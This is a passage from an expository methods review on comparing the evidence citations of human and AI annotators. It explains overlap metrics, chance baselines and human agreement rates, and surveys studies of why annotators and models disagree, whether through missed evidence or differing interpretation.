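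These figures depend partly on the judge. Two of the researchers labeled 70 claims, and their labels agreed well with the judging model's, with kappas of 0.86 and 0.81. When Grok 4.3 was the judge instead, the share of Claude Opus 5's quoted claims rated fully supported fell from 37.8% to 29.6%. The clinical claims packed several details into one sentence, so the rates may not apply to a simple "yes" or "no" label.

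The researchers had a model search the guideline sections that each answering model had received, looking for text to support the details its citations hadn't supported. The search found verbatim text for most of these details, which raised the share of Claude Opus 5's claims with full support from 37.1% to 85.1%. When a model cites less evidence than a human does, it may therefore have seen the rest and quoted too little.

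Better instructions reduce this problem. Zhang and colleagues originally asked models for a short passage. When they instead asked for a passage that supported every point of the claim, the share of quoted claims with full support rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points, and quotations became about 27% longer. One small model, GPT-4.1 mini, did worse with the new prompt, attaching genuine quotations to 21% of its claims, down from 36%.

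On the safety policies, a reviewer could do the same check using only the question, the label and the quotation. But the reviewer shouldn't discard every citation that seems too weak. If a model answers "yes" and cites sentence 4, a reviewer who doesn't regard "will seek" as a commitment will find that the citation doesn't support the label. The researchers want to explain this disagreement, so they should keep the citation and record the reviewer's objection.

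### Measuring the overlap

After these checks, each side has a set of cited units, such as sentences. Let H be the set the human cited and M the set the model cited. The number of units in a set is written |H| or |M|, H ∩ M contains the units that both cited, and H ∪ M contains the units that at least one cited. The usual measures are:

Precision = |H ∩ M| / |M|

Recall = |H ∩ M| / |H|

F1 = 2 |H ∩ M| / (|H| + |M|)

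Jaccard index = |H ∩ M| / |H ∪ M|

Overlap coefficient = |H ∩ M| / (the smaller of |H| and |M|)

Precision is the share of the model's citations that the human also cited, and recall is the share of the human's citations that the model also cited. F1 combines the two. The Jaccard index, which some studies call intersection over union, is the share of all cited text that both sides cited. F1 equals 2J / (1 + J), where J is the Jaccard index, so the two measures always rank a set of comparisons in the same order and there is little reason to report both.

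The overlap coefficient is 1 whenever one side cited everything the other did, even if it also cited more.

Suppose the human cites sentences 4 and 11 of the 12-sentence policy, while the model cites sentences 4, 5 and 6. Sentences 5 and 6 describe tests by the company's own staff. Together, the human and the model cite four different sentences, and both cite sentence 4, so the Jaccard index is 1/4, or 0.25. F1 is 2 × 1 / (2 + 3), or 0.4. The table compares this case with Cases A and B.

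| | Case A | Case B | New case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cites | 4 | 4, 11 | 4, 11 |
| Model cites | 4 | 4 | 4, 5, 6 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Recall | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| F1 | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| Jaccard index | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Overlap coefficient | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

No single score is enough to diagnose a disagreement. If the model had cited sentences 5, 6 and 11, every score in the last column would be unchanged, but the model would have left out the main statement about outside testing instead of the exemption. Researchers should keep a list of the sentences that only one side cited so they can show them to the other side.

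F1 and Jaccard work poorly when either side cites nothing, and they are undefined when neither side cites anything, because both then divide zero by zero. For texts where at least one side marks nothing, Kasner and colleagues use a separate score, 1 / (1 + n), where n is the number of passages the other side marked. The score is 1 if both sides mark nothing, 0.5 if one marks a single passage, and 0.25 if one marks three. Reporting these texts separately keeps a large number of empty pairs from raising the average.

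### Characters, sentences or passages

The scores also depend on which unit of text the program counts. Suppose the human highlights only the words "will seek" in sentence 4 and the model quotes the whole sentence. If the program counts characters, the Jaccard index is 0.16, because the highlight covers 9 of the sentence's 58 characters. If it counts sentences, the index is 1, because both cited sentence 4.

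Character overlap is useful when a few words matter, but it lowers the score when people have different highlighting habits. Sentence overlap avoids that problem, but it can hide a real difference if a sentence contains both a promise and an exception, and each side relied on a different half. Paragraph overlap is even coarser. If sentences 4 and 5 were in the same paragraph, citing either one would count as citing the same thing.

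Another option is to treat each quoted passage as one unit and decide how much two passages must overlap to match. DeYoung and colleagues counted a match when the Jaccard index of their words was above 0.5. By that rule, "will seek" wouldn't match the full sentence, since it contains only 2 of the 10 words. The threshold is a convention, and they don't claim that their measures are the best. For policies like the constructed example, I would be cautious about any rule that counts different highlighting habits as missed evidence. Comparing whole sentences is a sensible default, with the exact words kept for closer inspection.

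### How much overlap would chance produce?

In a short document, citing at least one sentence in common is a weak sign that a human and a model considered the same evidence, because it can easily happen by chance. Suppose the human cites two of 12 sentences and the model picks three at random. Of the 220 ways to pick three sentences from 12, 120 avoid both of the human's choices. The model will therefore share at least one sentence with the human in the other 100 cases, or about 45% of the time.

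In the new case, a single shared sentence gives an F1 of 0.4. Random choices would score at least that about 45% of the time, but would include both of the human's sentences only about 5% of the time. In a document of 100 sentences, random choices of the same size would share at least one sentence only about 6% of the time, so a shared sentence is much more informative there.

Random choice from the whole document is also too low a baseline, because annotators look for sentences on the right subject even if they misunderstand the question. If six of the 12 sentences concerned testing or audits, and both sides chose at random from only those six, they would share at least one sentence 80% of the time.

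Brandl and Eberle prefer Cohen's kappa to F1 for comparing citations because kappa corrects for chance agreement. In the new case, the human and the model agree on nine of the 12 sentences, since both cite sentence 4 and neither cites eight others. The agreement expected by chance is (2/12 × 3/12) + (10/12 × 9/12), or about 0.67, which gives a kappa of 0.25. This calculation requires fixed units, such as numbered sentences. Kasner and colleagues point out that ordinary kappa doesn't suit passages that can start and end anywhere.

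### How much do people overlap with each other?

A model's overlap with a human is hard to judge without knowing how much two humans overlap on the same task. Some published figures for human overlap are very low. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, asked paid online workers to mark errors in short summaries of hotel descriptions. On the longer descriptions, F1 between two groups of workers was about 0.20 when both the marked text and the error type had to match, and 0.34 when only the text had to match. On the shorter descriptions, the figures were 0.11 and 0.28.

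Poor work explains some of this. Only 24% of the workers passed the attention checks, and experts who reviewed a sample found no error in just over half of the marked passages.

Kasner and colleagues found that even correct model annotations overlapped little with human ones. They reviewed 216 model annotations by hand, half of errors in generated text and half of propaganda techniques in news articles, and judged about 50% correct. The correct ones had only 24% strict overlap with the human annotations, or 51% if the type of error or technique didn't have to match. They also reviewed 108 human annotations of errors in generated text and judged 45% correct, so those annotations were a poor standard for comparison.

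In both studies, annotators had to find errors or propaganda techniques, which meant deciding whether a text contained any. People often agree more when they instead mark the evidence for a label.

| What people marked | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence for checking facts against Wikipedia (DeYoung and colleagues) | F1 | 0.87 |
| Evidence for the opinion in a movie review (DeYoung and colleagues) | F1 | 0.80 |
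| Evidence for yes-or-no answers from Wikipedia (DeYoung and colleagues) | F1 | 0.62 |
| Signs of forced labor in news articles (Brandl and Eberle) | Jaccard | 0.73 |
| Evidence for or against climate claims (Brandl and Eberle) | Kappa | 0.36 |
| Errors in summaries of longer hotel descriptions, lenient (Schmidtová and colleagues) | F1 | 0.34 |
| Errors in summaries of longer hotel descriptions, strict (Schmidtová and colleagues) | F1 | 0.20 |

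The rows aren't directly comparable, because the measures and units differ. The figures for movie reviews and yes-or-no answers are probably too high, since DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority that included that annotator. The figure for climate claims may be low because the material was hard to judge. One claim was that the polar bear population had been growing, but it named no place or period, so annotators had to guess whether a passage about particular years was relevant.

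The lenient scores are more useful for studying disagreements over labels. A strict rule counts two people who cite the same sentence for opposite labels as having no overlap, so a difference of interpretation would look like missed evidence.

Because published figures differ so widely, there is little reason to use a fixed threshold such as 0.5. It is better to have two people label and cite the same sample of policies, and to use their overlap as the baseline for the model. If two careful people who agree on the label usually reach an F1 of 0.6, a score of 0.55 between the model and one of them does not show that the model is unusually likely to miss evidence.

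## What have citations shown about disagreements between people?

Some studies attribute more of the disagreements between people to missed evidence, and others attribute more to differences of interpretation. Which cause is more common seems to depend on how hard the evidence is to find and how clearly the codebook defines the labels.

### Crowd workers and official assessors

Kutlu, McDonnell and colleagues (2018), in *Crowd vs. Expert*, used excerpts to find out why paid online workers and official assessors disagreed about web pages. The assessors worked for the Text Retrieval Conference, where research groups test their search engines on a shared set of searches. They had judged how relevant each page was to one of 50 searches, such as "How do you identify a Norway Spruce?" The researchers then paid Mechanical Turk workers five cents a page to judge about 100 pages for each search. As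 in the 2016 experiment by McDonnell and colleagues, workers had to supply an excerpt of two or three sentences. The researchers collected 24,955 judgments, five for each of 4,991 pages.

The workers' majority view matched the official judgment on about 80% of the pages. The researchers sampled 200 of the remaining pages, and two of them each judged every sampled page before seeing anyone else's answer. They then read the official judgment and the workers' judgments and excerpts, discussed their conclusions, and chose the most likely cause of each judgment they disagreed with. They generally called a judgment human error if the page contained clear evidence against it, and looked for another cause if they could see a reasonable case for it. The work took about 30 hours.

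They found these main types of cause:

- Misunderstanding the search. One search was for the website of the Wilson's Disease Association. A worker marked a page "Definitely Relevant" and cited a passage about the symptoms of the disease.
- Missing relevant content. A worker marked a page as not relevant and supplied an unrelated excerpt, although the page clearly contained what the searcher wanted. This explained 40% of the researchers' disagreements with workers over a search for quotations from Fidel Castro.
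- Contradicting the excerpt. A worker cited a quotation from Sun Tzu but marked the page "Definitely Not Relevant" to a search for quotations from Sun Tzu.
- Spam. Some workers pasted in text from a different page.
- Different standards of relevance. An official assessor rejected a page with the first four lines of the theme song from *Mister Rogers' Neighborhood*, probably because the search was for the lyrics and the page didn't have all of them.
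- An ambiguous search. For a search about folk remedies for a sore throat, the official assessor apparently didn't count home or herbal remedies as folk remedies.
- Technical problems. Some pages didn't load, and others had lost their images, which mattered for a search for pictures of a hip roof.

Workers sometimes cited the same text and still disagreed. On a page about the Norway spruce, one worker cited a description of the tree's height, trunk and shoots but chose "Probably Not Relevant". Three others cited passages that included the same sentences and called the page relevant. All four had seen the description, so they must have disagreed about how much information the searcher needed. A rule about partial answers would help here.

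The table shows how often the two researchers agreed with each side and how they explained the judgments they rejected.

| | Official judgments (200) | Workers' judgments (1,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers agreed | 51.5% | 51% |
| Human error | 21.5% | 37% |
| Subjective considerations | 20% | 6% |
| Other reasons | 7% | 6% |

The researchers could agree with about half of each group because the workers were often divided. On these 200 pages, 226 of the 1,000 individual judgments matched the official assessor's. When all five workers disagreed with the official assessor, the researchers agreed with the workers on 58.5% of the pages.

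However, the researchers were more willing than the official assessors to call a page relevant. They disagreed with 63 of the 115 official "not relevant" judgments in the sample but with only 34 of the 85 "relevant" ones. Their looser standard may have led them to overestimate how often workers missed relevant content, since a stricter worker could have read the same text and rejected it.

Missed content accounted for 15% of the workers' 1,000 judgments, misunderstandings for about 14.5%, spam for 6%, and contradictory excerpts for about 1%. The sample overrepresented pages on which nearly all the workers disagreed with the assessor. After adjusting for this, Kutlu and colleagues estimated that missed content explained 12% of all disagreements, and misunderstandings and contradictory excerpts together explained 18.6%.

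A single misunderstood search can change these proportions. The researchers found that workers had misunderstood the search for the Wilson's Disease Association in 46 of the 80 judgments they inspected. That could be nearly a third of all the misunderstandings in the sample, so a clearer description of this search might have made missed content the leading cause.

The excerpts also revealed labels that appeared to be right by luck. These made up about 27% of the workers' judgments that the researchers agreed with. For example, a worker might choose the correct label but supply an excerpt from another page. In the whole collection, 2,878 judgments (11.5%) came with an excerpt that wasn't in the document.

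Only the workers supplied excerpts, so the researchers had to infer why the official assessors made their choices. They supposed that the assessor who rejected the page with four lines of lyrics wanted the full song, but the assessor may have overlooked the lines. The 20% figure for subjective considerations among official judgments therefore rests on weaker evidence than the 6% figure for workers. The researchers also couldn't divide the official assessors' errors into missed content and misunderstandings.

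Workers' excerpts were least useful for identifying missed content, because workers who miss relevant content choose "not relevant", and an excerpt seldom shows why they chose that label. A worker who gives an unrelated excerpt may have overlooked the relevant passage, or may have seen it and dismissed it. The researchers could have settled this by showing the worker the passage and asking again, but they didn't.

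### Lawyers and the facts of a case

Xu and colleagues tried to explain why their two specialists in human rights law highlighted different facts. They used 40 cases from the European Court of Human Rights, averaging 2,764 words of facts each. Applicants often allege several violations, so the researchers paired each case with every article of the European Convention on Human Rights that the applicant said a state had violated, which gave 76 pairs. For each pair, the specialists made a prediction and highlighted the facts behind it. They had already practiced on ten other cases and used them to refine the instructions.

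The highlights overlapped only slightly more than expected by chance. One specialist highlighted an average of 485 words per pair and the other 373. Word-by-word kappa averaged 0.24 and never exceeded 0.56.

To explain these differences, the researchers combined earlier lists of causes and revised the result with the two specialists. They divided the causes into those from the material and those from the annotator. The material may be open to several legal interpretations, present the facts confusingly, or leave out context that an annotator needs. Annotators may be careless, struggle with the software, or have different training and opinions. Their views and the law may also change over time.

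The researchers then looked for measurable signs of some of these causes and tested whether the highlights overlapped less when a sign was present. The last column of the table below shows how much of the variation in overlap each factor accounts for, calculated from the published test results.

| Factor | Kappa without it | Kappa with it | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| The court's database omitted the allegation | 0.278 | 0.086 | 24% |
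| The allegation concerned Article 6, on fair trials | 0.260 | 0.150 | 7% |
| The court's judges split over the outcome | 0.218 | 0.344 | 11% |
| The court listed the case as a key case | 0.242 | 0.249 | Less than 1% |

Missing context was the most important factor in the disagreements. The court's database usually lists only the main allegations, so the researchers added the subsidiary ones from the judgments. But they didn't tell the specialists which allegations were subsidiary, and the specialists said this affected how they read a case. Article 6 caused a similar problem because it has many parts, and the specialists didn't know which was at issue. In both situations, more precise instructions might have helped more than closer reading.

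Overlap was also lower in cases with more paragraphs, and the number of paragraphs explained about 7% of the variation. A split among the judges had the opposite effect to what the researchers expected, and they suggest that the law may have settled since those judgments. The factors may be related, so their percentages can't be added, and even the strongest explains only about a quarter of the variation.

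The article is inconsistent about whether the specialists highlighted more similar facts when they predicted the same outcome. In the discussion, overlap is higher when their predictions differed, which would suggest that they often interpreted the same facts differently. Under the coding rule in the methods, however, the higher kappa (0.341) belongs to pairs with matching predictions and the lower one (0.225) to pairs with different predictions, which would be much less surprising. Until someone checks the published data, the result isn't good evidence for either cause of disagreement.

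### Missed information or unclear definitions?

Two studies of research papers reached nearly opposite conclusions about why people disagree. Geiger and colleagues, as already described, traced most of their disagreements over machine-learning papers to missed information. Vinatier, Freyermuth and colleagues (2026), in *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, attributed many of the errors in their labels to unclear definitions.

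The medical study checked 303 articles for 13 practices, such as sharing data and registering a study in advance. Three master's students labeled the articles, with two independent sets of labels for each, and an expert resolved disagreements. After a language model was run on the same articles, the expert rechecked some of the human labels for three practices. He corrected 21 of 66 labels for data sharing, 10 of 60 for the use of reporting guidelines, and 10 of 55 for registration. Vinatier and colleagues write that a sizable share of the corrections, especially for data sharing, reflected disagreement about definitions rather than oversight.

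This could happen with the data-sharing label. If an article said its data were available on request, the researchers counted that as an intention to share, even though the article's authors might later refuse. A student who thought this statement too weak to count would choose a different label after reading the same sentence.

Neither team collected citations from its annotators or published a count of causes, so both accounts are general impressions. Differences between the studies may still help explain the contrast.

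| | Geiger and colleagues | Vinatier and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | 200 research papers from many fields | 303 articles from ten medical journals |
| Questions | Up to 15 | 13 |
| Practice documents | 40 | 10 |
| What the team examined | Initial disagreements, every week | Labels that remained after an expert had resolved disagreements |

Document length alone can't explain the contrast, because both teams read full research articles. But length does seem to affect how often people miss evidence. In the study of web pages, overlooking relevant content accounted for about 41% of workers' errors overall, 69% on very long pages, and 83% on pages that were hard to read. The last two figures come from only 21 and 31 pages, respectively.

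Annotators have much less to overlook in a short text. In *ToxiREX*, the dataset of toxic comments, most of the genuine disagreements were subjective, usually because annotators interpreted a comment differently. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (2026) examined 100 short items in which three workers had labeled the relation between two pieces of text, such as whether one added detail to the other. A major source of disagreement was that workers emphasized different parts of the text. They could easily have read all of it, so differing citations in a text this short are weak evidence that someone missed a passage.

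The location of the evidence may matter more than the length of the document. The machine-learning papers followed the conventions of many fields, whereas medical journals often put data-sharing plans and funding sources in separate statements. Their position varies by journal, but a reader who knows to look for one of these statements is less likely to miss it.

The number of questions is also a poor explanation, since 15 is close to 13. How the questions depended on one another may have mattered more. Geiger and colleagues asked some questions only if an earlier answer made them relevant, so one missed passage could produce several disagreements. For example, a labeler who missed that people had labeled a dataset would also give the wrong answer to later questions about who those people were and how they were trained.

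Differences in the codebooks and training fit the contrast better. Geiger and colleagues adapted their questions from an earlier study, clarified the instructions, and practiced on 40 papers. Their weekly discussions may also explain why differences of interpretation became rarer. The students in the medical study practiced on 10 articles and could ask an expert when they were unsure, but a student who confidently misunderstood a definition would have had no reason to ask.

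Evidence from legal work also suggests that detailed instructions reduce differences of interpretation. Grossman and Cormack (2012), in *Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review*, studied a mock lawsuit in which law students and contract lawyers decided whether documents matched requests for evidence. The reviewers were given written guidelines for each request. The teams testing search methods could appeal the reviewers' decisions, and a senior lawyer overturned 2,652 of them. Grossman and Cormack reread a sample of these documents and found only about 5% were arguable, meaning that reasonable people could differ. They had expected the opposite. The comparable figure for subjective considerations was 20% on the web pages, where assessors had only a title and a one-sentence description of each search.

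The legal figure is probably too low for disagreements in general, because teams had good reason to appeal clearly wrong decisions. The distinction between a clear error and an arguable decision was also not consistent. Grossman, who had been the senior lawyer for one request, later rejudged ten of its disputed documents without seeing the earlier decisions. She repeated her original decision on five, reversed it on three, and called two arguable.

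A reviewer can also make a clear error without missing any evidence. One document used the phrase "rip it to shreds" figuratively, and a reviewer wrongly matched it to a request about destroying documents. The reviewer probably saw the phrase and misread it. Because Grossman and Cormack had no excerpts from the reviewers, they could show that most of the decisions were wrong but not how many reviewers had overlooked something.

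The two studies of research papers may differ largely because the teams looked for errors at different stages. If one medical student misses a data-sharing statement and another finds it, their labels differ, so the expert checks the article and corrects the mistake. But if both students misunderstand the definition in the same way, their labels match and the mistake stays in the data. A later check will therefore find relatively many errors of definition, even if missed evidence caused most of the students' initial disagreements. Geiger and colleagues looked at the initial disagreements, so both accounts could be correct.

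### Counting causes when both sides give evidence

The causes of disagreement can be counted more directly in the Cochrane reviews of trials on high blood pressure, because each review published the text behind its ratings. Yao and colleagues compared these texts for 183 disagreements about seven kinds of bias. Their results add up to 100 cases in which reviewers had extracted different information from the trial report, 51 in which reviewers had judged the same or similar information differently, and 32 that Yao and colleagues attributed to incomplete or unclear descriptions.

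The proportions varied greatly by question. Different information accounted for 10 of 11 disagreements about "other sources of bias", a broad category that could include almost anything in the report. It accounted for only 18 of 59 disagreements about whether the trial had concealed which treatment the next patient would receive. Another 18 of those 59 came from different judgments of similar information, and 23 came from incomplete or unclear descriptions.

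However, not all of the 100 cases should count as missed evidence. Two reviews assessed the same trial of a cholesterol drug. One reviewer wrote that the study had compared patients before and after treatment, and rated the risk of bias as high. The other wrote that the study had no placebo group, so the question about random assignment didn't apply, and rated the risk as unclear. The texts differ, but both reviewers evidently knew that the trial hadn't randomly assigned patients to the drug or a placebo. Showing them each other's evidence might not have resolved the disagreement, because they needed a rule for rating such trials.

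Review teams are more consistent with themselves than with one another. *Assessments of attrition bias in Cochrane systematic reviews are highly inconsistent* examined ratings of the bias caused by patients dropping out of a trial. Only 34 of 729 reviews gave different ratings for the same explanation, such as "No missing data". This suggests that when two teams rate the same information differently, the cause is often a difference in conventions rather than random mistakes.

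## What have citations shown about disagreements between models and people?

In the fisheries study, where people and models filled in the same form, Spillias and colleagues also used the citations to examine why the answers differed. The 33 papers concerned fisheries managed by local communities in Pacific island states, and one of the 11 questions was how the community monitors its fishery. Five people divided up the papers, so each of the 363 combinations of paper and question had one human answer. Three automated systems also answered all 363: a single run of GPT-4 Turbo, a combination of three runs of that model that kept every passage the runs had cited, and Elicit, a tool for extracting information from research papers. All three systems date from January 2024, so their error rates are a poor guide to current models.

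A separate team of four people scored each system's output as poor, fair or good in three ways:

- Choice of passage: whether the cited text was appropriate evidence for the question.
- Use of the passage: whether the answer was an appropriate summary of the cited text.
- Match to the human answer: how the answer and its passages compared with the person's.

The first two scores roughly separate finding evidence from interpreting it. If a model answered the question about outside testing by accurately summarizing a sentence about tests by company staff, it would score badly for choosing that sentence but well for how it used it.

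All three systems used their passages satisfactorily, but Elicit chose better passages than either version of GPT-4 Turbo. Elicit also matched the human answers best, with an average score above "fair", while the single-run version of GPT-4 Turbo scored below it. GPT-4 Turbo therefore seems to have had more trouble finding evidence than using it. However, the scorers knew which answers came from people and treated those answers as the standard. Even when a system scored well for using a passage, a person might have drawn a different conclusion from it, since a text can support more than one interpretation.

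### Did the paper contain an answer?

People and models often disagreed about whether a paper answered the question at all. People found an answer for 74% of the 363 combinations. The table compares this share with those of the three systems.

| Share of all 363 combinations | GPT-4 Turbo, one run | GPT-4 Turbo, three runs | Elicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and system agreed | 63% | 66% | About 73% |
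| Only the system gave an answer (false positive) | 15% | 19% | 27% |
| Only the person gave an answer (false negative) | 21% | 15% | Almost 0% |

Kappa was below 0.10 for all three systems. Elicit had the highest percentage agreement but a kappa below zero, because it answered all but one of the questions and so barely separated papers that had the information from those that didn't. The false-positive figures look low because people left only 26% of the combinations blank. A single run of GPT-4 Turbo gave an answer in more than half of those cases.

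The terms "false positive" and "false negative" assume that the person was right. In a false positive, the system may have found a passage that the person overlooked, and in a false negative, the person may have stretched a passage to fit the question.

Some false negatives probably occurred because the model missed evidence. For one paper, a human annotator listed poaching as a barrier to success. The single run of GPT-4 Turbo returned "No data", but the three combined runs found poaching and several other barriers. The model could evidently find the relevant text, but not every time. Across all the papers, combining three runs reduced false negatives from 21% to 15%, though false positives rose by four percentage points.

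The scorers flagged 56 combinations for a closer look, often because the human and model answers differed sharply or because they needed more of the paper to judge the answer. Two researchers, one from the team that had answered the questions and one from the team that had run the models, then checked the papers. They sorted the cases into three groups:

- In 28 cases, the model's answer was appropriate and often more detailed than the person's. Some people had missed details, such as one of the countries in a study.
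- In 7 cases, the model had clearly misinterpreted the question.
- In 21 cases, the model's answer was true but too general or too broad. When asked for the country, for example, GPT-4 Turbo answered "the South Pacific including Solomon Islands".

A model can cite real information and still answer the wrong question, as happened with the question about monitoring. The human annotator found no answer in a paper on Roviana Lagoon in the Solomon Islands. Elicit listed interviews, aerial photographs and satellite images as ways the community monitored its resources, but these appear to be the researchers' own methods. Showing Elicit more of the paper might not have helped. It would be better to add a note that the question excludes the researchers' own data collection.

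The 21 overly general answers also suggest that instructions need to be clearer about how specific an answer should be. But the 56 cases were not a random sample, so they don't show that models are right in half of their disagreements with people. The 28 cases also include both details that people overlooked and details they may have chosen to leave out.

### What happens when a model sees the passage?

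*Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) tested newer models on 24 papers about whether a virus similar to one that causes mammary tumors in mice also causes breast cancer in people. Three experts assessed each paper using a form, and four models filled in the same form in November 2025. The form called for written answers instead of quotations, but the researchers checked the differences against the original papers.

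For 75 written answers, they combined the three experts' responses into one and looked for differences between it and each model's response.

| Model | Left out something from the experts' answer | Added something the paper supported | Added something false or distorted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68 | 51 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64 | 62 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 67 | 62 | 0 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 66 | 62 | 7 |

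Models and experts each left out many points that the other included, but not necessarily because they overlooked them. The experts' answers differed from one another because each emphasized different strengths and weaknesses of a paper. A model also had to match the combined points of three people, which made omissions more likely.

Some of the models' omissions were more systematic. On questions about methods, they often did not comment on the sample size or mention the country where the study took place. When listing a paper's limitations, they were less likely than the experts to point out possible errors or missing information. A list of required topics on the form might reduce these omissions, whether the models overlooked the information or treated it as unimportant.

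A second experiment gives better evidence that the models overlooked contradictions. One person had found 13 contradictions in the papers, including inconsistent statements about which kind of mice a study had used. When the models received the full papers, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 identified only one of the 13, and the other two models identified none. The researchers then gave the models only the sections, figures or tables that contained the contradictions. GPT-5 found 12, Gemini 2.5 Flash found 11 and GPT-5 Nano found 9. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned no results because of technical problems.

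This is close to the counterfactual definition of missed evidence, since the models changed their answers when they saw the relevant text on its own. The researchers blame limits on the models' context windows, the amount of text a model can process at once, but they had chosen models with windows large enough for a whole paper and the form. The models therefore probably received the contradictory passages the first time and failed to connect them.

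The experiment may exaggerate how much a reminder would help, because every excerpt contained a contradiction and the models had far less text to search than in the full papers. A fairer test would include excerpts without contradictions and measure how often the models reported one anyway. In the full papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Nano reported a total of seven contradictions that they had invented or misunderstood.

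People missed evidence too. In the full papers, Gemini 2.5 Pro found three genuine contradictions that the person hadn't noticed, and GPT-5 found five. Two of the excerpts contained six more. Scoring the models only against the person's list would have counted these correct findings as errors.

### The same text and a different label

In other cases, the models understood a paper but applied the criteria differently from the experts. The form listed ten criteria for deciding whether a microbe causes cancer, such as whether infection comes before the disease. One paper compared changes in mouse populations with rates of breast cancer. Gemini 2.5 Pro judged that it met eight of the ten criteria, and Gemini 2.5 Flash judged that it met all ten. According to the researchers, the Gemini models understood the paper but interpreted the criteria very broadly.

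GPT-5's scores on these criteria were much closer to the experts'. In one case, GPT-5 was stricter than all three experts about whether a paper met a criterion. The researchers considered its reasoning valid and closer to the written definition. The experts may have been applying a looser rule than the written one, as annotators sometimes do when they rely on intuition. Since the Gemini models were too lenient and GPT-5 was occasionally stricter than the experts, the same codebook may need different clarifications for different models.

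In *LLM-Assisted Content Analysis*, Chew, Bollenbacher and colleagues (2023) used a model's reasons to examine such disagreements. They had GPT-3.5 label 100 documents from each of four collections and explain each label, while the human coders supplied only labels. One collection was Donald Trump's tweets, which are short enough for everyone to read in full easily.

Some of GPT-3.5's interpretations were too loose. It counted the Secretary of Homeland Security as a member of Trump's family because she belonged to his "political family". Others were too strict. It classified a tweet about Florida Highway Patrol troopers as not referring to the police, because they were a specific branch of law enforcement. The model's reasons also pointed to likely human errors. One coder had not counted a reference to Melania Trump as a reference to the president's family.

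However, GPT-3.5 could overlook part of the text even in a tweet. It reported no fully capitalized words in a tweet that contained "I LOVE YOU ALL". It also reported a hashtag where there was none. Its agreement with the original coders on whether a tweet contained a hashtag was 0.18 on Gwet's AC1, a measure similar to kappa that works better for rare labels, while two sets of human labels agreed at 0.96. Chew and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate different problems and didn't count how often each occurred.

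### Mentioning a criterion and applying it

Dunivin, Noori and colleagues (2026), in *Self-reflection in Automated Qualitative Coding*, counted the types of error a model made. They studied 3,149 emails from the Apache Software Foundation, which supports open-source software projects, in which members discussed whether projects had succeeded after a trial period. GPT-4o labeled each email for six themes that members might use to justify their views, such as the quality of a project's mentors, and gave a brief reason each time.

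The model did fairly well on a test set, with F1 scores from 0.74 to 1.00, but it found several themes more often than expected in the full collection. One of the researchers therefore checked 60 positive labels for each theme, or 360 in all. The errors fell into two groups. In misinterpretations, the model misapplied the theme's definition, for instance by treating a writer's statement that they were a mentor as a comment on the quality of mentoring. In what the researchers call meta-discussion, members debated a criterion in an email without using it to judge the project. They might argue, for example, about whether Apache really required a particular policy.

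| Theme | Wrong positive labels | Misinterpretation | Meta-discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mentor engagement | 53% | 52% | 7% |
| Technical and market importance | 47% | 45% | 3% |
| Cultural alignment | 27% | 20% | 12% |
| Policy compliance | 20% | 10% | 17% |
| Community vitality | 12% | 8% | 5% |
| Corporate involvement | 8% | 2% | 7% |

Some labels had both problems, so the last two columns can add up to more than the first. The percentages correspond to about 100 wrong labels out of 360, of which about 82 involved misinterpretation and 30 involved meta-discussion.

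The same distinction matters for safety policies. A policy might say, "Experts disagree about whether companies should commit to outside testing." This sentence mentions a commitment without making one. A model that cited it as evidence that the policy commits to outside testing would have found a relevant passage but misinterpreted it.

A second run of GPT-4o supports the view that these were problems of interpretation. For the four themes with the most errors, the researchers gave the model the same email, the definition, its earlier reason and a description of the two common errors. Although it received no new passage from the email, the model rejected 58% to 84% of the wrong labels, depending on the theme, and 79% to 100% of the labels it rejected were wrong. On a random sample of emails, this second step raised the estimated F1 from 0.55 to 0.79 for mentor engagement and from 0.52 to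 0.69 for technical and market importance.

The audit also showed that the researchers hadn't made it clear enough in the human codebook that an email should count only if the writer used the theme to make a claim about the project. They tightened this rule and corrected the model's instructions and some of the human labels.

This study can't show how often GPT-4o missed evidence, because a model that overlooks a passage usually answers "no", and the researcher checked only "yes" labels. The researcher was supposed to decide each label from the email and the definition alone, but also saw the model's reasons during the audit, and a persuasive reason could have influenced some decisions. Dunivin and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

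### Noticing a point and judging it

*The Human-Authorship Halo* (Haverals and Martin, 2026) offers a way to measure whether coders notice the same points separately from whether they judge those points the same way. In the study, AI models compared two versions of a short story in a given style, chose the one that better matched the style and explained their choice. For each explanation, coders recorded which of six types of argument it mentioned and whether each mention was favorable, neutral or unfavorable to each version. They also had to supply a short quotation for every mention.

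Two researchers coded 98 pairs of explanations. Three newer models, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, coded the same pairs as part of a much larger set. The table compares the two researchers with each other. It also compares the arguments that at least two models marked with those that both researchers marked.

| Type of argument | Two people: mentioned? (kappa) | Two people: favorable? (weighted kappa) | Models and people: mentioned? (F1) | Models and people: favorable? (weighted kappa) |
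|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a formal rule | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Word choice and sounds | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| Natural voice | 0.34 | 0.95 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| Clarity | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Originality | 0.27 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Fit with the genre | 0.49 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.99 |

Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, such as "neutral" instead of "favorable". Although kappa and F1 aren't directly comparable, coders clearly disagreed much more about whether an explanation mentioned a type of argument than about whether the mention was favorable.

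The models marked natural voice especially freely. They found 93% of the mentions that both people had marked, but those made up only 38% of what the models marked. Some of the rest may have been correct, since the human standard left out mentions that only one person noticed.

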